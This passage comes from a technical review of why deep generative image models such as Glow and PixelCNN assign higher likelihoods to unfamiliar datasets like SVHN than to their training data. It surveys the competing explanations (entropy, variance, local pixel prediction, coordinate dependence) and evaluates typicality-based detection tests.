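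The Glow results give a lower bound on the divergence, though neither paper calculates it. The model trained on SVHN scores 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN. By the identity, this is the entropy of SVHN plus a divergence that can't be negative, so the entropy is at most 2.057. The CIFAR-10 model scores 2.389 on the same images, so its divergence is at least 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.332 bits per dimension. Training on CIFAR-10 instead of SVHN therefore adds at least 1,020 bits per SVHN image, on average. For the FashionMNIST model on MNIST digits, the same subtraction gives at least 0.571 bits per dimension, or about 450 bits per image.

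The CIFAR-10 model fits house numbers much worse than another model of the same kind does. But house numbers can be encoded in so few bits that, even with the extra bits from this poor fit, the CIFAR-10 model needs 1.075 fewer bits per dimension for them than for CIFAR-10 images. The extreme case is a source that always produces the same grey image. Its entropy is zero, so all of the 0.589 bits per dimension the model needs for that image, about 1,800 bits in total, is divergence.

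The identity also explains the asymmetry. Under a model trained on SVHN, the average negative log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 images is at least their entropy. If that entropy is above 2.057, the average for SVHN images, then CIFAR-10 images must have a lower average log-likelihood than SVHN images, and the divergence widens the gap.

However, the scores are only upper bounds on the entropies. They don't prove that CIFAR-10 has the higher entropy, because part of its 3.464 is misfit too. The misfit is at least 0.11 bits, since the original Glow scored 3.35. It seems very plausible that varied photographs have a higher entropy than cropped house numbers, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume so. But they note that entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and they leave a direct comparison of the two terms to future work.

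The identity concerns averages, but a detector has to classify single images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to apply the result to individual images. When one image is drawn at random from each dataset, the difference between their log-likelihoods has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the unfamiliar dataset has the higher average log-likelihood, the unfamiliar image has the higher likelihood with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². For example, with μ = 3,300 bits and σ = 1,500 bits, this probability is at least 79%. The reversal then holds for most pairs, as the histograms and the diffusion model's AUROC also show.

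If a perfect model gave zero density to every house-number image, the divergence would be infinite and no reduction in entropy could offset it. Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model would show the reversal, and so about whether it comes from density itself or from the trained networks.

### The volume term in a flow

A flow's log-likelihood is the log-density of the mapped vector z plus a volume term. Nalisnick and colleagues computed the two terms separately for Glow. The log-density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope for unfamiliar images, but the volume term was higher by a larger margin, so SVHN had the higher likelihood overall.

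Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that the volume term also dominates Glow's likelihood within CIFAR-10. They ranked the test images by likelihood and by each term alone. The likelihood ranking had a rank correlation of 0.998 with the ranking by the volume term and 0.59 with the ranking by the density of z, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

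This makes the volume term seem to be the cause, so Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow without its influence. In each main layer of Glow, a small network uses half of the values to compute two sets of numbers. The layer multiplies the remaining values by one set and adds the second. The modified version only adds, so its volume factor is the same for every image and can't raise the likelihood of one dataset relative to another.

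SVHN still got the higher likelihood in the modified flow, even though the volume term could no longer affect the comparison. SVHN's advantage there had to come entirely from the density of z. In ordinary Glow, that density had counted slightly against SVHN, so the volume term produced the reversal.

### The variance explanation

The constant-volume flow is also simple enough for an approximate analysis. Suppose that both datasets have the same mean image m. Near m, one can approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic:

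log p(x) ≈ log p(m) + g · (x − m) + ½ (x − m)ᵀ C (x − m),

where g is the gradient at m and C is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Averaged over either dataset, the linear term vanishes, because x − m averages to zero. What remains of the difference between an unfamiliar dataset q and the training data is

½ tr[C (Σ_q − Σ_train)],

where each Σ is a covariance matrix and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Around a peak of the density the curvature is negative, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher average log-likelihood. With a single variable and a standard normal density, for instance, log p(x) is a constant minus x²/2. Data with mean 0 and variance 1 lose 0.5 on average, while data with variance 0.5 lose only 0.25.

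For the constant-volume flow, the paper arrives at an approximate advantage for SVHN of

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian for z and each α depends on the flow's weights for one colour channel. The three numbers are the amounts by which the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in each channel, summed over the 1,024 pixels. No choice of weights makes the expression negative. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

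Two further observations are consistent with lower variance raising the likelihood. Of the colour datasets compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, and SVHN had the highest likelihood under the ImageNet model. Moving every pixel value towards 128, which reduces an image's contrast and variance but leaves its content recognisable, also raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

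### What the analysis assumes

The formula rests on four simplifications, and some of them are severe.

The quadratic is accurate only near the mean image, but real photographs are far from it. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call the approximation crude.

The SVHN and CIFAR-10 means are only roughly equal, differing by up to just under 38 of the 256 pixel levels at a single position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance in the first colour channel averages about 0.048 for SVHN and 0.060 for CIFAR-10. If the means differed by 28 levels everywhere, the squared difference would be about 0.012 and would cancel SVHN's advantage in that channel. The actual differences may well be smaller at most positions, but the maximum alone is not enough to conclude that they are negligible.

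The derivation also assumes that the flow's second derivatives are zero. This would hold if the layers added fixed numbers, but they add numbers that a neural network computes from the image. If the second derivatives were zero everywhere, the flow would be a linear map plus a constant, and the model would be an ordinary Gaussian. The derivation therefore doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the reversal would occur in any constant-volume Glow, whatever its weights.

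Finally, the covariance matrices are assumed to be diagonal, which would mean that neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that matching means and smaller variances in each dimension give little information about the joint distribution. A ball in the hole of a doughnut has the same mean as the doughnut and can have less variance in every direction, but the two do not overlap.

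They also fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is exactly quadratic, so the first and third simplifications introduce no error here. The Gaussian's average log-likelihood was about 5,060 on CIFAR-10 test images and −199,300 on SVHN, with an AUROC of 1.0. Two flows built from fully connected networks also separated the datasets perfectly. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, AUROCs ranged from chance to 0.92.

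These results show that a model can avoid the reversal without modelling images well. If the log-likelihoods are in natural units and the pixels are scaled as in the paper's plots, the Gaussian scores about 4.6 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, far worse than Glow. The size of the SVHN gap also calls for some caution, because a full Gaussian severely penalises any deviation in directions where its training images hardly vary. Even a slight difference in how the two datasets were stored or processed could produce a large gap.

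### Faint noise and simple images

Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation by adding faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN images. The noise raised the variance of the pixel values only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10. Yet the likelihood of SVHN under Glow fell below that of CIFAR-10, which should not have happened if variance were decisive.

The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the tiny rise in pixel variance fits a *standard deviation* of 0.0064, or about 1.6 pixel levels. The entropy-plus-divergence identity explains why such slight noise has such a large effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 levels has an entropy of about 2.7 bits per dimension, and an image with independent noise added has at least as much entropy as the noise. Ignoring clipping at the ends of the pixel range, noisy SVHN therefore takes at least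 2.7 bits per dimension under any model, compared with 2.389 for clean SVHN under the CIFAR-10 model. The rest of the rise past 3.464 must come from the divergence, which is plausible because the noise is unlike anything in the training photographs.

The contrast experiment fits the same account. Halving the contrast of continuous pixel values lowers their entropy by one bit per dimension, but it also lowers their variance, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The noise experiment can, because it raises the entropy while leaving the variance almost unchanged.

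Simple images also tend to receive higher likelihoods within a single dataset. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood under several models and, separately, by JPEG file size, smallest first. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels one at a time. Smooth images with plain backgrounds ranked highest, and busy, textured ones ranked lowest.

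Models can give simple images higher likelihoods even when they were trained on few or no simple images. Lu and colleagues retrained three models on only the tenth of the training images with the lowest likelihoods, which are mostly complex. The new likelihood rankings still correlated with the originals at 0.80 or above. The researchers then trained each model on a single complex image. Glow's ranking still correlated with its original at 0.84 or above and iGPT's at 0.94 or above. PixelCNN++'s correlation dropped to 0.13, and it instead gave higher likelihoods to images that resembled the training image in colour and texture.

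## Is the fault in the trained model or in density itself?

A model trained on CIFAR-10 might give house numbers a high density because it has learned the distribution of its training images badly. A more accurate model should then remove the reversal. But the true distribution might also have a high density at house numbers, in which case even a perfect model would rank the images in the wrong order.

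A perfect model can produce a reversal, as the four-symbol example in the previous section showed. Researchers dispute whether image models fail for this reason.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

The most detailed case against the trained models comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They studied Glow and the similar RealNVP, whose main layers are called *coupling layers*. Each leaves one group of values, a, unchanged and uses it to shift and scale the rest, b:

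y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a)),

where a neural network computes the shifts t and the log-scales s from group a. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the log-likelihood, so training favours large ones. But large scales also make y_b large, which lowers the Gaussian density of the final vector. The network can afford large scales only if −t is close to x_b, which means that it can predict one group of pixels from the other.

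If the typical squared prediction error for a single value is v, the log-scale that brings the result back to variance 1 is s = −½ log v. Halving the typical error divides v by four, which adds one bit to the log-likelihood.

RealNVP often divides the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each pixel it predicts has known neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained such a flow on images of clothing (FashionMNIST) and found that it also predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well. Its scales were largest in backgrounds and other patches of uniform colour, where a pixel almost certainly matches its neighbours. This would explain why simple images get high likelihoods.

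Kirichenko and colleagues then made the layers predict the bottom half of the image from the top half, or the reverse. The first layer predicted its half poorly, but the later layers predicted theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothing can't predict the top of a digit from its bottom, so they conclude that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decodes it.

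If these mechanisms cause the reversal, obstructing them should weaken it. One obstruction was a *cycle mask*, which makes information about part of the image pass through three layers before it can affect that part again. Another was a narrow *bottleneck* in the networks that compute s and t.

| Flow | Trained on FashionMNIST | Trained on CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkerboard | MNIST more likely | SVHN more likely |
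| Top and bottom halves | MNIST still more likely on average | SVHN still more likely on average |
| Cycle mask | FashionMNIST more likely | SVHN slightly more likely |
| Narrow bottleneck | FashionMNIST more likely | SVHN slightly more likely |

The changes eliminated the reversal for clothing and digits but only reduced it for faces and house numbers. Flows have the capacity to do better. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained them to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, the flows separated the two.

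Flows also did much better on features than on pixels. The features were 1,792 numbers per image from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Flows trained on the features of SVHN or CelebA detected the other datasets with AUROCs close to 1. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.73. High dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels, since the features have more than half as many dimensions as the images.

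But this experiment doesn't show that the pixel models were inaccurate. The density of an image's features is a different quantity from the density of its pixels, so a perfect model of one could rank the same images differently from a perfect model of the other. Training on labelled photographs had also given EfficientNet information about which differences between images matter.

### Models without coupling layers

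Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested whether local features also dominate the likelihood in PixelCNN, which has no coupling layers. They compared an ordinary PixelCNN with a *local* one that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. Samples from the local model have plausible textures but no recognisable objects. The table gives bits per dimension.

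| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

Using context beyond the local window reduces the code length by 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 400 bits per image, but doesn't reduce it on SVHN. A detector needs this kind of difference, but it is small compared with the roughly 3,000 fewer bits that an SVHN image takes to encode than a CIFAR-10 image.

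*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports results for a *residual flow*, an invertible residual network that also has no coupling layers. The flow's likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.026 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.016 for CelebA against SVHN, so coupling layers can't be the only cause of the reversal with house numbers. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, however, the AUROC was 0.88, so the result on that pair depends heavily on the architecture.

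### The shape of the prior

A flow or VAE maps images to a simple distribution, the *prior*, which is usually a single Gaussian. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) argues that this choice contributes to the reversal. Many datasets form separate clusters, such as shoes and trousers. A continuous invertible map can't turn one connected region into two separate ones, so some density must remain between the clusters, where unfamiliar inputs may lie.

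They demonstrated this with a flow trained on two clusters of points in the plane. With a single Gaussian as the prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training distribution and −4.87 for unfamiliar points between the clusters. With a prior made of two Gaussians, the average for the unfamiliar points dropped to −40.11. The single Gaussian made the unfamiliar points hard to detect, but their average log-likelihood was still lower than that of the training distribution.

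Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow on FashionMNIST trousers and sneakers, using a mixture prior that assigned each class its own Gaussian. This prior raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680, and the models gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. Mixture priors also lowered the likelihood of SVHN images under models trained on part of CIFAR-10.

But the reversal persisted when Kamoi and Kobayashi trained models with a single Gaussian on trousers alone or sneakers alone. They acknowledge that a mismatch between one Gaussian and two classes can't explain this. The mixture prior may help for another reason, since its components have to be far apart, which can push unfamiliar images into the low-density space between them.

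### Would a perfect model give house numbers any density?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the reversal to estimation error. They argue against the *typical-set explanation*, which places unfamiliar images where the true distribution has a high density but little total probability, like the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. That explanation requires the true distribution to give unfamiliar images some density. Zhang and colleagues assume instead that familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give house numbers a density of zero, and any density a trained model gives them is an error.

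Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, who explain the reversal by the low entropy of simple datasets, partly agree. If SVHN and the training distribution do not overlap, SVHN's divergence from a perfect model would be infinite, and its likelihoods would be far lower than those measured. They therefore accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

The disagreement depends on the fraction w of the true CIFAR-10 distribution that consists of images distributed like SVHN. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would need at most log₂(1/w) more bits for an SVHN image than a perfect model of SVHN would. The reversal would disappear only if this penalty exceeded the difference in entropy between the two distributions. The best scores in the previous section, 3.35 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.057 for SVHN, suggest a difference of about 1.29 bits per dimension, or 3,970 bits per image. On that estimate, a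 perfect model of CIFAR-10 would show the reversal on average unless w were below about 10⁻¹¹⁹⁵.

The scores are only upper bounds on the entropies, so the estimate is rough. But even if the true difference were a tenth as large, w would have to be below about 10⁻¹¹⁹, a fraction too small to distinguish from zero with any dataset. One mislabelled house number in a trillion images would add only 40 bits to a perfect model's score on house numbers. Whether a perfect model would show the reversal therefore depends on how strictly one defines "the distribution of CIFAR-10", and the images don't determine that definition.

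By the same arithmetic, a tiny error in the model is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the true fraction is zero but the model assigns a trillionth of its probability to house numbers. Its average score on CIFAR-10 gets worse by about 10⁻¹² bits per image, which no test could detect, yet it gives house numbers a far higher likelihood than animals and vehicles. So even if estimation error is the cause, a model with a better test score isn't necessarily a better detector.

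In a related result, Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density with the same value at every training image and arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other images. The two densities have the same training loss, so which one the model learns depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

### Changing the coordinates

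Le Lan and Dinh argue that a density threshold is unreliable even with a perfect model and no dispute about overlap, because density depends on how the input is represented. If y = f(x) for an increasing function f, the density of y is p(x)/f′(x). Stretching a region therefore lowers its density and compressing it raises the density, even though each y still corresponds to exactly one x.

If f is the cumulative distribution function F, then F(x) is the probability of a value up to x. Its slope is p(x), so the density of F(x) is p(x)/p(x) = 1 between 0 and 1. All inputs then have the same density, and no density threshold can separate them. Other maps reverse the order of the densities. For a standard normal variable, the cumulative distribution function of a narrower normal distribution, with standard deviation 1/√2, does this.

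| | Density at x = 0 | Density at x = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original coordinate | 0.399 | 0.0044 |
| After mapping x to F(x) | 1 | 1 |
| After the narrower function | 0.71 | 64 |

The same construction works in many dimensions if one transforms the coordinates one at a time, each conditional on the ones before it.

Ordinary changes to an image can also change its density a lot. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and we square them all. The density is then divided by 2x for each value x, so it rises by a factor of 5 where x is 0.1 and falls by a factor of 1.8 where x is 0.9. A dark image gains about 3.2 bits per dimension over a bright one, roughly three times the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow. As Li and colleagues point out, the ratio of two densities stays the same, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor.

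This argument shows that a density threshold has no fixed meaning, but it doesn't explain the reversal in every model. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, and renaming the possible images doesn't change their probabilities. The PixelCNN in the table above assigns probabilities directly to whole-number images, and it still shows the reversal, scoring 2.13 on SVHN and 3.12 on CIFAR-10.

But discrete probabilities depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model of breeds gives a typical dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat breed, so dogs look more unusual than cats. A model of species would give dogs and cats the same probability. Both models could be perfect, but the species model is more useful for detecting other animals.

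### High density on thin regions

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) combines likelihood with *local intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can vary without leaving the region where the model puts its probability. A busy photograph can vary in many more of these directions than a plain image can. The method uses this dimension as a measure of simplicity and sets thresholds on both the dimension and the likelihood, as described in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026).

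An input passes only if both numbers are high enough, because a high density on a very thin region can carry almost no probability. Suppose a 100-dimensional model draws nearly all its samples from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it draws from a second Gaussian that is 100 times narrower in 50 of the directions. The density at the centre of the narrow Gaussian is then 10⁻²⁰ × 100⁵⁰ = 10⁸⁰ times the highest density of the wide one, but nobody would ever see a sample from the narrow one. Images of house numbers could occupy such a region in a model of CIFAR-10, which would explain why they can have a high density but not appear among the model's samples.

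This account fits well with the entropy-based one. Narrowing a distribution by a factor of 100 in one direction lowers its entropy by log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so a distribution on a thin region has low entropy. Unlike entropy, which describes a whole dataset, local dimension can be estimated for a single image, as a detector requires. A likely weakness is that the method may reject simple images from the training distribution, such as an aeroplane against a clear sky, because they also have few directions of variation.

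Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that their identity doesn't apply directly to models that put all their probability on a lower-dimensional surface. They cite one such model, an *injective flow* trained on FashionMNIST, that correctly gave MNIST digits a lower likelihood. They suggest that these models may be less sensitive to entropy, but they haven't tested this.

### Do better density models detect more?

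If inaccurate models were the whole problem, detection should improve as models fit their training distribution better. Li and colleagues tested this in two settings. In one, they fitted Gaussians to a trained classifier's features for ImageNet pictures, using one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance matrix. They then gradually replaced that matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. The likelihood of ImageNet pictures fell, but detection of pictures from other classes improved at every step.

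In the other setting, they trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst likelihoods on CelebA detected these images poorly. Detection improved as likelihood rose, then declined among the flows with the highest likelihoods.

They give a one-dimensional example of how this can happen. Familiar inputs come from a normal distribution centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model, centred at 0, ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar inputs terribly, but it ranks inputs from left to right and has a higher AUROC of 0.921.

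The bad model does better only because the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right. If they were centred at −2, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the perfect model's would still be 0.855. The example shows that a model that fits the data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it gives no reason to prefer a bad model when the unfamiliar inputs are unknown. The perfect model also ranks the two groups correctly on average, so this isn't an example of the reversal.

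Li and colleagues also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a much stronger image generator trained on ImageNet. As the detection score, they used its diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. When they added noise to the texture pictures, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on them. Learning to remove noise from objects and scenes evidently helped it do the same for textures, much as RealNVP's pixel predictions carried over from clothing to digits.

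### Why the reversal is rare in tables of data

Kim, Phee and Yoon tested a simple flow on 47 *tabular* datasets, whose inputs are rows of measurements rather than images. They trained it on half of the normal rows in each dataset and used its likelihood to separate the remaining normal rows from anomalies. Its average AUROC was 0.86, higher than that of any of 13 other detectors. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 0.47.

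They don't count yeast as a case of the reversal because their definition compares the flow with other detectors. Most of the others must outperform the flow, and the smallest margin among those that do must exceed a threshold, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 in the main test. On yeast, eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5. But the definition is so strict that a single detector that beats the flow only slightly rules out a reversal, so the simple count of one dataset in 47 is better evidence.

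Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features, and these features are less strongly related to each other than pixels are. In four image collections, the estimated number of independent directions was at most 2% of the number of pixel values, compared with 39% to 81% of the number of features in four tabular datasets.

To test the effect of dimension, they used independent component analysis, which rewrites each image as a combination of roughly independent components, and kept only some of the components. These are the AUROCs of a flow trained on what remained:

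| Trained on | Tested against | 1,024 components | 30 components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Reducing the number of dimensions weakened the reversal, but it also weakened detection where detection had worked, and no reversed pair rose above 0.5. Low dimension therefore seems to shrink an existing difference in likelihood without changing its direction. This can explain why extreme reversals are rare in tabular data, but not why the flow detects anomalies so well there.

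A more direct reason may be that anomalies in tables, such as faults or fraud, are often scattered and irregular. They would then have higher entropy than normal rows, and the entropy identity would predict the correct order. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the entropies of normal and anomalous rows, so this is a guess.

### Which observations separate the explanations

Much of the evidence fits every account. For instance, Lu and colleagues corrected the density ranking of SVHN and CIFAR-10 by adding faint noise to SVHN, and Kim and Yoon did the same for SVHN and CelebA. Noise raises the entropy, makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, and thickens thin regions.

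Better-fitting models are no more reliable at detecting inputs far from the training data, but this doesn't settle the question either. We would expect this result if density itself were at fault, but also if the models made errors too small to noticeably change a likelihood score.

When Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the bottleneck in a flow trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihood of MNIST digits fell while that of FashionMNIST stayed the same. Two flows can therefore fit the clothing images about equally well but rank the digits differently relative to them, so at least one flow must be wrong about the digits. For this pair of datasets, the ranking depends on the architecture, and a perfect model of the clothing images need not give digits the higher likelihood.

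There is no comparable result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Glow, PixelCNN and the residual flow all give SVHN the higher likelihood. The Gaussian that Just and Ghosal fitted to CIFAR-10 does not, but it fits CIFAR-10 far worse than Glow does. Either a perfect model would also give SVHN the higher likelihood, or the accurate models tested so far share the same error.

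## Does testing for typicality repair the failure?

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns unusually high likelihoods to images of house numbers, so a rule that rejects only low likelihoods accepts them. One repair is to reject images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. Researchers can try this without knowing whether the fault lies in density itself or in the trained model, because the rule only compares the likelihoods the model assigns.

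### The typical set

The *typical set* of a distribution p contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average, the entropy H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where ε is a chosen margin. For the 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian described earlier, the negative log-likelihood is a constant plus half the squared distance from the centre. The squared distance averages 3,072, so the condition becomes

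½ |‖x‖² − 3,072| ≤ ε.

The typical set is therefore the thin shell around radius √3,072 ≈ 55.4 that contains nearly all samples. The log-density at the centre is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than in the middle of the shell (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits).

Samples almost never fall near the centre because that region has so little volume. At half the radius, the density is about 2¹⁶⁶² times higher, but a shell of the same relative thickness has 2⁻³⁰⁷² times the volume.

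A one-sided threshold on the density accepts the centre wherever the threshold is set. The negative log-likelihood of the samples has a standard deviation of √1536 ≈ 39 nats, and the centre's value is 39 standard deviations from the average. A two-sided test with ε = 118 nats therefore rejects the centre while accepting about 99.7% of samples.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suspected that image models behave similarly. A model trained on FashionMNIST assigned the all-black image the highest density of any image tested, but nobody had seen the model generate one. The model trained on CIFAR-10 likewise never generated anything like a house number.

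### A test for batches

Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a test for a batch of M images that all come from the same source:

1. Estimate the entropy as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from held-out familiar images. For each batch, compute how far its average negative log-likelihood is from the estimate.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these deviations.
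4. Reject a new batch if its deviation is above the threshold.

The threshold comes from held-out images because a model usually gives its training images a slightly higher likelihood than new images of the same kind. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test rejected. The test wrongly rejected between 0% and 5% of familiar batches.

| Model and training set | Unfamiliar set | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
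| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
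| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For the CIFAR-10 model, the false alarm rate was 1%. Ten images of house numbers were therefore enough for reliable detection, although each probably had a higher likelihood than most of the model's training images.

These results are weaker evidence for the typical-set explanation than they seem. The typical set is defined by the model's own entropy, which can be estimated from images that the model generates. When Nalisnick and colleagues estimated it this way for the Glow model of FashionMNIST, the test rejected no NotMNIST batches, even at M = 25. The successful version tests whether a batch's likelihoods differ from those of the training images, whatever the reason for the difference. An ordinary t-test for a difference in average likelihood did about as well, rejecting 44% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and 100% at M = 10. All of these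 results are also consistent with the explanation of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who attribute the reversal to estimation error.

### One image at a time

The average of M independent values has a standard deviation √M times smaller than that of a single value, so a small difference between two datasets becomes easier to detect as the batch grows. If the negative log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are normally distributed with the same spread, a rejection rate of 42% at M = 2 implies that the two averages are about 1.7 standard deviations apart. The test should then reject only about 19% of single images but 99.7% of batches of ten, which fits the measured 100% for batches of that size.

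The same assumption predicts an AUROC of 0.80 for single images. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) measured 0.790 with a newer kind of flow. That is much better than the raw likelihood's 0.105, but still far from reliable detection.

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that most applications need a decision about each input, whereas the batch test assumes that a batch is either all familiar or all unfamiliar. With the gap above, one house number among nine CIFAR-10 images shifts the batch average by only 0.17 standard deviations of a single image, while the threshold is about 0.8, so the test would rarely detect it. The test is better suited to detecting that a camera or data source has changed than to screening individual images.

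They also proved a bound on how often familiar data fall outside the typical set:

P(familiar batch outside) ≤ (KL² + variance / M) / ε².

Here KL is the divergence from the true distribution to the model, and the variance is the variance of the model's log-likelihood over familiar inputs. For the Gaussian above and a perfect model, KL is 0 and the variance is 1,536. To guarantee at most 1% false alarms, this bound requires a margin of 392 nats for single inputs but only 39 for batches of 100. Maximum-likelihood training reduces KL but doesn't directly reduce the variance, which matters most when M is 1.

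### Different images with the same likelihood

Larger batches don't help if the average likelihoods match. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with batches of M = 150 images. Under the same normal assumption, that rejection rate corresponds to a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation between the two datasets' average likelihoods.

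The small gap between the averages is enough to explain this result. Nalisnick and colleagues instead find it unsurprising because they consider CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, and their proof that the test works for large batches makes an exception for subsets. Their explanation is wrong because the two datasets have no classes in common, and because the exception covers the opposite case, in which the typical set of the unfamiliar data lies inside the model's.

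Two other failures were more severe. Under a Glow model trained on faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces. The average for the CIFAR images was closer to the entropy estimate than the average for held-out faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and accept the faces. The PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST letters almost exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as clothing, and the test rejected 1% of the letter batches at every batch size, which is no more than would be expected from false alarms.

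Such a match arises when a low entropy exactly offsets a high divergence, by the entropy-plus-divergence identity. The earlier four-symbol model needs 1 bit for A, 2 for B and 3 each for C and D, which averages 1.75 bits on its training source. An unfamiliar source that emits A a quarter of the time and B the rest of the time also needs 1.75 bits per symbol on average. Its code lengths vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.43 bits against 0.83, so its batches look more typical than batches from the training source.

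The same thing happens with images. Bomatter and colleagues tested single images with a flow trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihoods of faces fell in a narrow band within the broad range of CIFAR-10 likelihoods, and the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.421, worse than chance.

Whether the likelihoods match also depends on the model. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the test rejected 99% of NotMNIST batches at M = 2, but with the PixelCNN it did not. Nalisnick and colleagues still detected every batch of ten letters with the PixelCNN by using a different test, which compared how the log-likelihood changes when the pixels change. The PixelCNN responded differently to letters and clothing, but the difference didn't appear in the likelihood.

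### The annulus test and WAIC

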